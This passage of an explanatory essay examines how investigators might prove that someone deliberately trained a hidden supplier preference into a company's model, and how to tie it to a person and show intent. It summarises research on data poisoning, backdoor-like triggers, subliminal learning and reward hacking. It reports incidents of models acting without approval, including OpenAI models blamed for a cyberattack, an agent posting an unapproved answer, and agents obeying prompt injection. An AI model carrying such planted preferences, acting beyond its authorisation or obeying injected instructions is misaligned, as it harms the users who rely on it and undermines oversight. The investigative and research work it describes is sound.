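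In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and extended it to 12 open models. They trained a second copy of each open model on secure code to subtract the effect of training on code in general. GPT-4o again became worse, by 23 percentage points on a test of deception. Only two of the open models became significantly worse in both of their training runs, and each had more than 200 billion weights. Larkfield's model has 400 billion, so Ilves's lawyers could reasonably argue that it is susceptible.

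Emergent misalignment doesn't favour any particular party, so the experts can ask Larkfield's model a broad set of questions about deception, violence and lawbreaking. If it answers those normally but favours one delivery firm, emergent misalignment is a weak explanation. Timing may also help a little. Schreiber and Goldstein's open models had learned, on average, 93 per cent of the coding task before the misbehaviour appeared. A preference that a model learns directly from its training examples should start to grow while it is still learning them.

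A behaviour can be confined to narrow conditions without anyone having designed it that way, so a prosecutor can't prove design from the narrowness alone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The others were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

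In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time if its instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string. Without those instructions, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent. A tester who did not know how the model had been trained might have called this behaviour a backdoor, although nobody had chosen a trigger.

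These accidental triggers were features that the bad training examples had in common, such as fish or code formatting. If Larkfield's model favours Reeve's firm only for deliveries in one city, and most of the batch's examples came from that city, an accident is quite plausible. It is much less plausible if the trigger is a meaningless phrase that appears in the 800 suspicious conversations and nowhere else.

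### Lopsided examples

Ilves's best defence may be the simpler explanation that whoever wrote the practice conversations used the same name whenever they needed a well-run supplier, and the model learned to prefer that name.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, collected behaviours that developers seem to have taught by accident. When a user asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the right answer was 13. They could trace such behaviours to their causes in Tülu 3 because its maker, Ai2, had published the training data. Just 220 of the roughly 940,000 examples taught the model who had made it, and it then sometimes credited Ai2 with other companies' models too. A suspicious person could see this as a secret loyalty to Ai2.

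Tülu 3's training data also included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the correct response was that he didn't. The model learned to deny true claims in the same format, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When Murray and colleagues retrained it with fewer of these questions, or with added questions about real inventions, the false denials became less common. Larkfield's experts would get the same kind of result from their neutral batch whether the original was careless or deliberate, so they cannot use retraining to tell which it was.

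They have to read the 800 conversations instead. An author who merely reused a name would probably let Reeve's firm win when its bid was better. Conversations in which it wins with a higher price and a worse delivery record are much harder to explain as an accident. Counter-examples like those that kept Lamerton and Roger's loyalties narrow would also be suspicious, because a careless author would have no reason to write them. Conversations in which the assistant ranks the firm fairly whenever the user mentions an audit would be even stronger evidence of intent.

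### Preferences inherited from another model

If the batch contains little or no praise for Reeve's firm, the defence can argue that the preference came from another model. Companies often use one model to write training data for another, and the second model can pick up the first model's preferences even when the text never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning.

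*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard outputs that contain anything besides numbers and separators. They train a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining outputs, without telling it anything about cats, and ask for its favourite animal. In some cases, the student names cats far more often than it did before training.

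Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, and found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model, whose teacher favoured wolves, mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent before training.

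Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect without LoRA, though in a model with only 160 million weights. When the teacher and student started as the same model, 97 per cent of students showed a stronger preference than every control student, and the typical gain among those was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pre-training data in a different order, 19 per cent of students beat every control, typically by less than one point. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two larger models from different families, Qwen and OLMo, for any of the three animals tested.

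So the experts should first find out which model wrote the batch. If it was an earlier version of Larkfield's own model, a strong inherited preference is possible. If it was an unrelated company's model, these results suggest a weak effect or none. The experts can then have that model compare the same bids, without special instructions, and see whether it favours Reeve's firm.

They could also scan the batch for hidden preferences, using a method from *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) that finds and blocks them. The paper also shows that such preferences transfer in eight new kinds of training task, but with uneven strength. In a text-summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while one for giraffes did not transfer at all. Because the results vary so much between animals, an expert should be cautious about predicting whether a preference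 for a delivery firm would transfer.

An insider could use subliminal learning deliberately by telling the teacher to favour Reeve's firm. The batch would look clean, but the instruction might remain in the AI-assistant histories.

### Flawed rewards and skewed web text

In reinforcement learning, a badly designed scoring program can teach a model behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose Larkfield's program gave points for rankings that matched buyers' past decisions. If Reeve's firm had won many contracts, the model would learn to favour it, but it would also learn to favour other firms that had won many. The experts can test whether it favours those firms too. A line in the scoring code that gives extra points only to Reeve's firm would be hard to explain innocently, and an expert could read it to the jury.

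Flawed rewards can also worsen a model's behaviour beyond the task being scored. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment in which models that learned to exploit their scoring became misaligned in other areas, even though the training contained no harmful content. Dubiński and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which a model was still misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback. But as with insecure code, a general decline in behaviour would not explain why one delivery firm gains.

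If Larkfield kept its checkpoints, the experts' tests on them should already show whether skewed web text caused the preference. The experts can also give the city's bids to other companies' models, which were trained on much of the same web text, and test bids from other delivery firms that have had equally good press.

### Poisoning by outsiders and suppliers

Somebody outside Larkfield could have planted the preference in web pages the company collected or in data it bought. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested how much poisoned data this takes. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

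With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger. With 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this made little difference. For them, the poisoned documents were a tiny share of the training data:

250 documents × 1,680 tokens ÷ 260 billion tokens = 0.00016 per cent

Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning of an existing eight-billion-weight model. The number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

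A marketing agency could easily publish 250 web pages. Reeve's firm might have hired one to do so, or a rival might have done it to embarrass Reeve. But Souly and colleagues planted very simple behaviours and did not test whether these survive realistic post-training. Another of their backdoors made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data gradually weakened it. Poisoned web pages would also have affected the model during pre-training, so they cannot easily explain a preference that first appears in the procurement run.

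Suppliers are harder to rule out because their data often goes into later, smaller runs. Souly and colleagues point out that companies often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Larkfield should get the supplier's own copy of the file it delivered and compare its hash with the hash of the file used in the run. If the supplier's copy already contains the 800 conversations, the investigation moves to the supplier's staff. If it doesn't, somebody probably added them after delivery. A dishonest supplier could produce a cleaned-up copy, so a hash recorded at delivery would be better evidence.

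The signs of design that undermine an innocent explanation do not show whether Ilves or an outsider was responsible, because either could have chosen an arbitrary trigger and written careful counter-examples. Only the route by which the data reached the training run distinguishes the two.

### An AI agent acting without instruction

Engineers now let AI agents write code, prepare data and start jobs from their accounts, so Ilves could say that an agent wrote the batch and chose Reeve's firm on its own. A jury might well take this seriously. In July 2026 OpenAI said two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. Futurism's *Panic Stations* describes a more ordinary incident, in which an in-house agent posted an inaccurate answer on a company forum without approval from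 the engineer who had consulted it, and a colleague acted on the answer.

The agent's session log should show where it got the firm's name. This defence fails if the name first appears in Ilves's request, but it is a good one if the agent took the name from an old sales demonstration in the company's files. The experts can also give the same request and files to the same version of the agent 50 times. If it never chooses Reeve's firm, it would probably do so less than about 6 per cent of the time. Without the log or the exact request, the prosecutor would struggle to disprove this defence.

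### The Grok episodes

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, publicly explained three odd behaviours of its chatbot Grok in 2025. It attributed two to employees or unauthorised changes and one to the model's own reasoning.

In February, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin blamed an unnamed employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said Musk was not involved. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change, and that the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help".

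The wording leaves little doubt that whoever wrote the line wanted Grok to disregard those sources. The motive is less certain because the account of it comes from the employer. The record also does not show an attempt to hide the line, which was in a prompt that users could read.

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, which instructed it to give a specific response on a political topic (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI also said that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches*, 2025).

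If xAI's account is right, somebody deliberately changed the prompt and avoided review, which is stronger evidence of wrongdoing than there was in February. But the public record does not establish who did it or why. CNN's *A rogue employee was behind Grok's unprompted white genocide mentions* reported that xAI did not identify the employee or answer a question about discipline. CNN also noted that Musk had made similar claims about South Africa, but this does not show that he was involved in the change. Grok also blamed a "rogue employee", but its explanation is worthless as evidence because a chatbot has no personal knowledge of who edited its prompt.

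The July episode is much closer to the Larkfield case. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) asked the new Grok 4 for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering "Israel". Willison got Grok to repeat its system prompt and found no instruction to consult Musk. When he asked instead whom "one" should support, Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison. In *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers*, AFP ran its own tests and found that Grok referred to Musk only on certain questions.

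Willison guessed that Grok looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later and added a line to the prompt telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The effect of changing the question's wording fits this account, since a model trained to promote Musk's views would presumably do so with either wording. Grok's searches were also visible.

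Still, the missing instruction shows only that the behaviour did not come from the prompt Willison saw. Somebody could have trained it into the weights, and the public cannot check this without access to the checkpoints or training data, which it does not have. The record shows that Grok sometimes consulted Musk's views, but it contains no good evidence that anyone intended this and is not enough to rule it out.

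### How much each piece of evidence should count

Investigators can combine evidence by starting with prior odds, which are how likely deliberate insertion seemed compared with other causes before they considered the evidence. For each piece of evidence, they then multiply the odds by how many times more likely that evidence is if somebody at Larkfield deliberately inserted the preference than if the preference has another cause.

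Suppose the prior odds of deliberate insertion are 1 to 100. The experts find that all 800 conversations name Reeve's firm as the best supplier, and judge this 50 times more likely if the insertion was deliberate than if it was not. They also find that the name was added after a colleague had reviewed the batch, and judge this 20 times more likely if the insertion was deliberate.

1/100 × 50 = 1/2, or odds of 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33 per cent

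1/2 × 20 = 10, or odds of 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91 per cent

The second step is valid only if the two findings are independent, meaning that learning one would not change how likely the other is under either explanation. They may well not be. Suppose Larkfield used a script to insert a random supplier's name into each conversation after review, and a bug made it insert the same name every time. That one mistake would produce both findings. Once the experts know that all 800 conversations name one firm, the bug becomes the leading innocent explanation, and it already predicts that the name went in after review. The second finding might then be only twice as likely under deliberate insertion:

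1/2 × 2 = 1, or odds of 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent

The general rule, with D for deliberate insertion, N for any other cause, and E₁ and E₂ for the two findings, is:

P(D | E₁, E₂) / P(N | E₁, E₂) = P(D)/P(N) × P(E₁ | D)/P(E₁ | N) × P(E₂ | E₁, D)/P(E₂ | E₁, N)

The last fraction assumes that E₁ is already known. If three experts run the same prompts on the same checkpoint and get the same result, the second and third results add almost no evidence, because anything that misled the first expert would mislead the others.

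The prior is even easier to dispute. With the original factors of 50 and 20, prior odds of 1 to 1,000 would give a final probability of 50 per cent, and prior odds of 1 to 10 would give 99 per cent. The defence could point out that models have many odd behaviours and that nearly all of those researchers have explained were accidents. The prosecutor could reply that very few of those behaviours make money for an executive of the company that built the model. Nobody has a count of deliberate insertions in commercial models that could settle the argument.

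Reeve's stake in the firm is also weaker evidence if many people at Larkfield have similar stakes. Suppose 30 managers each own part of a different supplier, and the model accidentally favours 5 per cent of all suppliers. On average, 1.5 of those managers would benefit by chance. Investigators should therefore find out how many employees have such interests and whether the model favours their firms as well. If they have already used Reeve's stake to justify a higher prior, they must not count it again as evidence.

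## Tying the change to a person

Reeve's stake in the delivery firm suggests a motive, but it does not show who edited the procurement batch. The training records identify only an account, and someone other than its owner may have been using it.

To tie the change to a person, investigators identify the account that made it, then the device that was using the account, and then the person who was using the device.

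### From the change to an account

At Larkfield, adding the 800 conversations to the batch and starting the run that trained the model on them were separate acts. Ilves admits starting the run, but that doesn't show who added the conversations, so investigators need the history of the file as well as the launch record.

A launch record may not name a person, because companies often start jobs through a service account, which belongs to a program rather than an employee. If a scheduler starts every approved run at midnight under its own account, investigators have to find the request that queued the job and the account that sent it.

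The name on a code change can be false. Git, the system most programmers use to save versions of their code, takes the author's name and email address from settings on the programmer's machine, so a programmer can enter a colleague's instead. The server's log of which account uploaded the change is better evidence. A digital signature is better still, if the programmer kept the signing key where nobody else could use it.

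### From the account to a device

A sign-in record usually gives a time and a network address, and sometimes an identifier for the device. How much it proves depends on who else could have signed in. Teams sometimes share a password or an access key, especially for machines that several people look after. If eight people knew the password, the account name only narrows the search to those eight people. Investigators should search old chat messages for the password, because people often send passwords that way and later forget who received them.

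After Ilves signs in, the server gives his browser a session token, a long random string that it accepts in place of his password until the token expires. Anyone who copies the token can act as Ilves without knowing the password or triggering the second check on his phone. One sign of theft is the same token being used from two places at once. Some companies tie each token to a secret key stored inside the laptop, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. If Larkfield did this, the defence would find it much harder to suggest that someone stole his session.

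A network address alone may not show who made the change. An office network assigns each device an address for a limited time, so investigators need the network's log to find out which laptop had the address at the time of the change. On a home connection, everyone in the household may share one address.

Even if the activity came from Ilves's laptop, somebody could have been controlling it remotely. A forensic examiner would look for remote-access software and compare the laptop's history with the server's. If the laptop holds drafts of the 800 conversations and a record of the upload, the change probably began there. If it holds neither, and nobody has wiped anything, a stolen session becomes more plausible.

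### From the device to a person

Investigators now need records of where Ilves was and what he was doing. The most useful records are those that neither he nor his rivals at work could change.

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Door badge log | Which card opened a door, and when | Somebody borrowed the card or followed a colleague in |
| Camera footage | Who entered the room or sat at the desk | It rarely shows what was on the screen |
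| Office Wi-Fi log | Which part of the building a phone or laptop was in | A phone can be on a desk while its owner is elsewhere |
| Sign-in approval on a phone | Somebody with access to Ilves's phone approved the login | He may have approved a request he did not make, out of habit |
| Laptop unlock record | Whether the user gave a fingerprint or typed a password | A fingerprint at 9 a.m. does not show who was typing at noon |
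| Personal phone | Messages, calls and location around that time | Its owner may have wiped it or left it at home |

Larkfield can usually search a laptop that it owns. Police generally need a warrant, or Ilves's consent, to search his own phone.

If the account made suspicious changes on several occasions, investigators can check who was in the building each time. This works badly for office hours. Suppose there were 12 such sessions during the working day, and each of Ilves's 200 colleagues is in the building 90 per cent of the time. On average, 56 of them would have been there for all 12:

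200 × 0.9¹² ≈ 56

Three sessions after 10 p.m. would be more informative. If each colleague is there on 5 per cent of evenings, hardly anyone would match by chance:

200 × 0.05³ = 0.025

The true number would be higher, because people who work late tend to do it often. Investigators should also check anyone who was on call on those nights, since the guilty person may not have been in the building.

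Investigators first have to compare the door system's clock with the clock used to log uploads. If the door system runs four minutes slow, a suspect may seem to have left before an upload that he stayed to finish. An event recorded by both systems, such as a power cut, shows how far apart the clocks are.

Much of this evidence is deleted before anyone looks for it. Companies commonly overwrite camera footage after a few weeks, so Larkfield's footage was probably gone by the time the city's buyer noticed the rankings. Badge logs and sign-in records take up little space, so they are more likely to survive.

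### When an administrator can edit the logs

Administrators can often delete log entries or add false ones. Some can also reset Ilves's password or use a support tool to sign in as him. A log that names Ilves is weak evidence against him if the other suspect runs the logging system.

Investigators should compare the log with records that this administrator could not reach. The company that handles Larkfield's sign-ins may have its own copy, as may the cloud provider. A real training run also leaves traces in the job queue, the storage system's read log, the chip usage figures, and the bill. Somebody who invented or moved a run would have to alter all of these consistently. Missing entry numbers or a gap in logging would suggest an attempt to alter them.

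File dates are much easier to fake than logs, because anyone who can write to a file can usually set its modification date to any date with an ordinary command. Backups are a good check: if the procurement batch differs between Monday night's backup and Tuesday night's, somebody changed it between the two, whatever its modification date.

Reeve probably can't edit a log, but she could have asked someone who can. Investigators need a list of everyone who had administrator rights that week, including anyone who gained or lost them.

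### When an AI agent uses the account

An AI agent that works for Ilves normally has his permissions, so the logs may show his account doing things he never saw. Unless the agent chose Reeve's firm by itself, investigators have to find out who was instructing it.

Agents make it harder to use records of where people were. Ilves could give an agent a task at 6 p.m. and go home, and the agent could upload the batch at midnight. The badge log would seem to give him an alibi. Investigators should compare his movements with the time of the instruction rather than the time of the upload.

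Several people can influence one agent. If Ilves told it to follow the notes in a shared planning document, everyone who could edit that document could change what it did. Agents also sometimes obey instructions an outsider has hidden in a file or web page, an attack known as prompt injection. So the agent's session log is much more useful if it includes everything the agent read. The edit history of a shared document could lead investigators to someone other than the account's owner.

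A company can avoid some of this trouble by giving each AI agent its own identity, so that the logs show whether Ilves or an agent working for Ilves made a change.

### ByteDance v. Tian Keyu

Tian Keyu, a student who later took a master's degree at Peking University, joined ByteDance's commercial technology team as an intern in 2021. The company dismissed him in August 2024. In October it said that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). It also said that its online services were unaffected and that rumours about 8,000 chips and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated.

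ByteDance then sued Tian in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court. TechNode reported that the company wanted 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. Bloomberg later saw the ruling, and 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) relays its report that the court found a breach of contract, ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and made him forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan is about equal to his three years' wages plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so it may already include the forfeited wages.

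ByteDance appealed. The Chinese technology outlet 字母榜 reported in *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) that the appeal was still undecided and the first judgment unpublished on 16 October 2026. Searches up to early December found no report of a ruling on the appeal.

Most of the public detail comes from a dispute that month. Tian gave his account on a podcast released on 12 October, and former colleagues soon published a long statement contradicting it. 字母榜 compared both accounts with the notice ByteDance sent its staff in November 2024.

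| | ByteDance's notice | Former colleagues' statement | Tian's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | March to July 2024 | About five times in some ten days |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training jobs | Altered shared software and model files, and stopped jobs | Stopped or froze jobs, using a program that GPT wrote for him |
| Whose work | His team's research | Two projects, LlamaGen and Goku | One fellow intern's |
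| Why | Unhappy with how the team allocated resources | Short of computing power for his own project | The intern was shutting down other people's jobs |

Tian rejects the word "poisoning" and told Bloomberg that what he did was a vigilante act. His admission settles who stopped the jobs on those five or so occasions, but the colleagues rely on records for everything else.

They say that on the morning of 30 July 2024 a team member found altered training software on one machine. The login record showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had signed in. When the team leader asked him why, Tian said he had wanted to study the code. The team had no further direct evidence and shelved the matter that day. On 31 July another colleague found files in Tian's personal directory that looked like tools for disrupting training. The team spent the day comparing them with the faults of the previous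 months, and ByteDance's security staff later questioned him.

If the login record is complete, it is good evidence about that one machine. But the colleagues also allege that somebody left a way to send commands through a shared drive. If so, a person could perhaps have changed the machine without signing in, and the login record would not include everyone who had the opportunity.

The files seem more damaging, because they reportedly matched faults the team had been unable to explain. But according to the colleagues' description in 虎嗅网's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), the shared storage let members of the group read and write files in one another's personal directories. The team also questioned Tian a day before anyone found the files. In that time he could have deleted them, and someone else who knew he was a suspect could have planted them, though there is no public evidence that anyone did.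 The storage system's record of which account wrote each file, and when, would be the obvious way to check.

The timeline is harder to prove. The colleagues allege that whoever replaced the system files restored their original modification dates, and 字母榜 reports the same allegation about the recorded owners. If these allegations are true, the dates and owners on those files can't show who replaced them or when. Version control may not help either, because *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, an unsigned 2024 report attacking Tian, says the changes were inside containers that Git did not track.

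To support the March allegation, the colleagues published what they say is Tian's entry in the company's code repository, showing a change to a model file that LlamaGen depended on. LlamaGen's author reportedly solved the project's problems by downloading a fresh copy of that file, which supports the claim that the old copy was faulty. But the name on a Git entry can be false, so ByteDance would need the server's upload log to show that Tian had altered the file.

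The dates of the failures do not prove much by themselves, because large training runs often stop for innocent reasons. 动察Beating's *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫”* (2026) cites Meta's figure of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. At the same rate per chip, a run on 1,000 chips would stop about once every two days:

419 ÷ (16,384 × 54) × 1,000 ≈ 0.47 interruptions a day

The colleagues say that Goku's training at first stopped every day or two, which would be normal for a run of roughly that size, but that later it could hardly run for two or three hours. That failure rate is about 20 times the normal one and needs an explanation. ByteDance could compare the times of those failures with when Tian's account was active.

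The colleagues also say that Tian attended the meetings where they discussed the faults and adjusted his code to avoid whatever they planned to check next. Whether or not this is true, a team that suspects sabotage should stop sharing its findings with everyone who had access.

The statement's weight depends partly on who made it. 字母榜 counts five named people behind it, including LlamaGen's first author and two of Goku's joint first authors. 凤凰网's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) counts three and reports, based on their online profiles, that they had interned at ByteDance. They were therefore probably in a position to know, but this does not confirm their account. Neither ByteDance nor Tian replied to 凤凰网's questions.

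Tian's earlier statements are also in dispute. 动察Beating describes a screenshot that circulated in October 2024, in which he said he had already left the company and that another person had altered the code and blamed him. People inside ByteDance said at the time that he repeatedly denied responsibility and complained to the police about false rumours. In 2026 he said he had never blamed anyone else and had gone to the police to find out who had written posts about the affair. A false denial would hurt his credibility, but someone would first have to authenticate the screenshot. He also says he explained everything and apologised at a large online meeting in late July 2024. A recording of that meeting, if one exists, could show what he admitted before any lawsuit.

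Tian's admission about one intern's jobs does not prove that he altered anything else. In an American court, a judge could let the jury hear about it as evidence that he had the access and the skill, but the prosecutor could not argue that a person who did one bad thing must have done the other. The same rule would apply to the colleagues' accusation that he presented an open-source model's output as his own project's progress.

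Tian says that GPT wrote the program he used. If the service kept the conversation, that record might help to settle how far his actions went. It would show what he asked for and when, and neither he nor his colleagues could have edited the provider's copy.

The ruling leaves most of this open. According to 虎嗅网, ByteDance sued for a wrongful act that harmed it, but the court reportedly found only a breach of contract. Tian's admission might have been enough to establish that breach. Until the court publishes its judgment, outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the longer timeline or did not need to rule on it. A civil court does not decide whether conduct was criminal, though some Chinese outlets have treated the finding as a sign that this conduct was not.

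### Two American cases

Davis Lu, a Houston software developer for an Ohio-based company, all but identified himself in his sabotage. In March 2025 a federal jury convicted him of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August Judge Pamela Barker sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025), citing a local news report, identifies his employer as the power management company Eaton.

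Lu's code would lock out every user if the company disabled his account. He named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", which the US Department of Justice says is short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's list of user accounts. According to the department, the code took effect when the company dismissed him on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users worldwide.

Anyone can type a colleague's initials, so the name alone might have been an attempt to frame Lu. The condition is harder to explain as a frame-up, because the code checked Lu's account and did its damage when he lost his job. A colleague who wanted to frame him would have had to plan for his dismissal and accept the damage to the company. It is unclear from public reports whether Lu appealed.

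Larkfield's model also contains a name, but it is that of Reeve's firm. The name points investigators to Reeve, who profits but may never have touched the training system, and nothing in the model's behaviour points to Ilves.

In the other case, OpenAI staff found a recording device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. These allegations are untested. Alfozan did not enter a plea when he first appeared in court on 13 October.

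According to the Justice Department, security footage showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. That shows opportunity, but an employee could have many reasons to walk past a conference room. ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026) reports stronger evidence from an FBI affidavit, which alleges that a hidden camera recorded him checking the device. If the footage is clear, it connects him to the device itself.

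The complaint calls the object "Recording Device 1", which suggests there was at least one more. Finding a matching device among a suspect's belongings would be valuable in any such case, because that evidence would not depend on the employer's cameras or logs. The nearest equivalent at Larkfield would be finding a draft of the 800 conversations on Ilves's home computer.

OpenAI also said it used its AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it. That can be a quick way to find a suspect, but in court, prosecutors would still need the footage and records behind the conclusion so that the defence could check them.

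OpenAI believes it found the device about two days after somebody installed it, so recent footage was still available. Investigators who discover a tampered batch that early could leave it in place and watch who returns to it. But this would give the suspect time to destroy evidence, so they should copy everything first.

### The case against Ilves

Suppose Larkfield's storage history shows that Ilves's account uploaded the 800 conversations at 9.42 p.m. on a Tuesday, a day after a colleague approved an earlier version of the batch. Ilves says he started the run the next morning without knowing the file had changed.

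The cloud provider's log contains the same upload, so an administrator at Larkfield is unlikely to have invented it. The session began on Ilves's laptop that morning, and the company ties its session tokens to the laptop. The network log shows that the laptop was on the office Wi-Fi at 9.42 p.m. A thief with a copied token could not have produced these records.

The badge log seems to help Ilves, however, because it shows him leaving at 6.50 p.m. His laptop was still on his desk. Reeve's card and those of four engineers did not leave the building until after ten. If the investigation stopped here, a jury could reasonably doubt that Ilves made the upload.

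The laptop's history shows that an AI agent made the upload after waiting for another job to finish. The provider's copy of the session includes an instruction from 6.31 p.m. to rewrite 800 conversations so that Reeve's firm wins. Ilves was still in the building then, and his phone had approved a new sign-in two minutes earlier. He could still say that somebody else used the laptop while he was away from his desk, but somebody also used it to message his partner about dinner at 6.30 and 6.33. The same messages are on his partner's phone, and the replies give no sign that the partner found them odd.

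The same records could also point to someone other than Ilves. Suppose the instruction at 6.31 was only to finish the batch using the examples in a planning document, and the document's history shows that Reeve's account had added the firm's name that afternoon. Ilves might then have passed on a change he never read. Investigators would have to start again with Reeve's account and find out which device was using it and who was at the keyboard.

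If Larkfield sued Ilves in civil court, the account and the laptop might be enough to identify him, unless he could explain the badge log. A prosecutor would need the agent's instructions, the phone approval and probably the messages about dinner.

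## Proving that the person meant it

The instruction Ilves gave the AI agent at 6.31 p.m. shows that he wanted 800 conversations in which Reeve's firm wins, but not why. If the prosecutor charges wire fraud, as in Jian Wu's case, the jury must find that Ilves intended to deceive somebody out of money or property. Ilves could answer that he was preparing a safety test and never meant the conversations to affect a model that customers used.

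People who commit fraud rarely write down their purpose, so prosecutors usually have to prove it from the circumstances. A judge may tell jurors they can infer that a person intended the ordinary consequences of an act. But in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) the Supreme Court ruled that the judge must not tell them to presume it, because the prosecutor has to prove intent. Jurors know what usually happens when somebody sets fire to a house, but not what 800 conversations do to a model with 400 billion weights, so the prosecutor has to show what Ilves expected.

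### Circumstances that point to intent

The findings in this table are examples of what investigators at Larkfield might turn up.

| Circumstance | Possible finding | Innocent reading | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Reeve had offered Ilves a job at the delivery firm | He was talking to several employers | The offer depended on the rankings |
| Preparation | He first tried similar conversations on a small model | Engineers often try out a batch this way | The trial measured only how Reeve's firm ranked |
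| Specificity | One firm wins all 800 comparisons, even with worse bids | He used one name to make a test easy to score | His earlier tests all used invented names |
| Concealment | He changed the batch after a colleague had approved it | He was correcting mistakes in a hurry | He described the change as a formatting fix |
| Knowledge of the effect | He compared the rankings before and after the run | It was a routine check | He saw the shift and left it out of his report |
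| Benefit | Reeve paid him $40,000 | She was repaying a loan | There was no loan, and a message from before the run mentions the sum |
| Later conduct | He deleted chats after the city complained | He deletes old chats every month | Only his chats with Reeve are missing |

The comparison of rankings could be the most valuable of these findings, since Ilves could no longer claim he had not foreseen the effect. Investigators should check whether he opened the results, because companies run many such comparisons automatically and staff do not read all of them.

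Warnings can also prove what a person knew. Just Security describes a California case in which Marjorie Knoller's dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 incidents in which they had threatened people or other dogs, or got out of control. People had repeatedly told Knoller that the dogs were dangerous, so she could hardly say she was unaware of the risk. A tester's message telling Ilves that the model seemed to favour one delivery firm would make it similarly hard for Ilves to claim ignorance.

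Specificity helps less here than it did in ruling out an accident, because someone preparing a safety test would also design conversations in which one firm wins with worse bids.

Concealment is easy to misread. Ilves might have changed the batch after review because he had missed a deadline, or because the company did not allow him to use that AI agent. Investigators should ask whom he hid the change from and what that person would have noticed. If he told the reviewer it was a formatting fix, he misled the colleague most likely to ask why a single firm always won. Acting openly does not prove innocence either, since Davis Lu put his own initials in the code that locked out his employer's staff.

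Reeve's stake in the delivery firm gives Ilves no motive unless something connects him to Reeve, such as a payment or a promised job. The kind of help Ilves gave can also suggest what he wanted. Just Security draws two tests from the Backpage and FedEx cases: how detailed the help was, and whether it was also useful to people doing nothing wrong. The 800 conversations help only one supplier, whereas a batch that made the model better at comparing bids would help every good supplier.

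### The Beijing deletion case

Wang, an engineer in Beijing, destroyed another department's AI models and then said it was a mistake. Prosecutors used his private messages to dispute this. The fullest public account is by 张 and 张.

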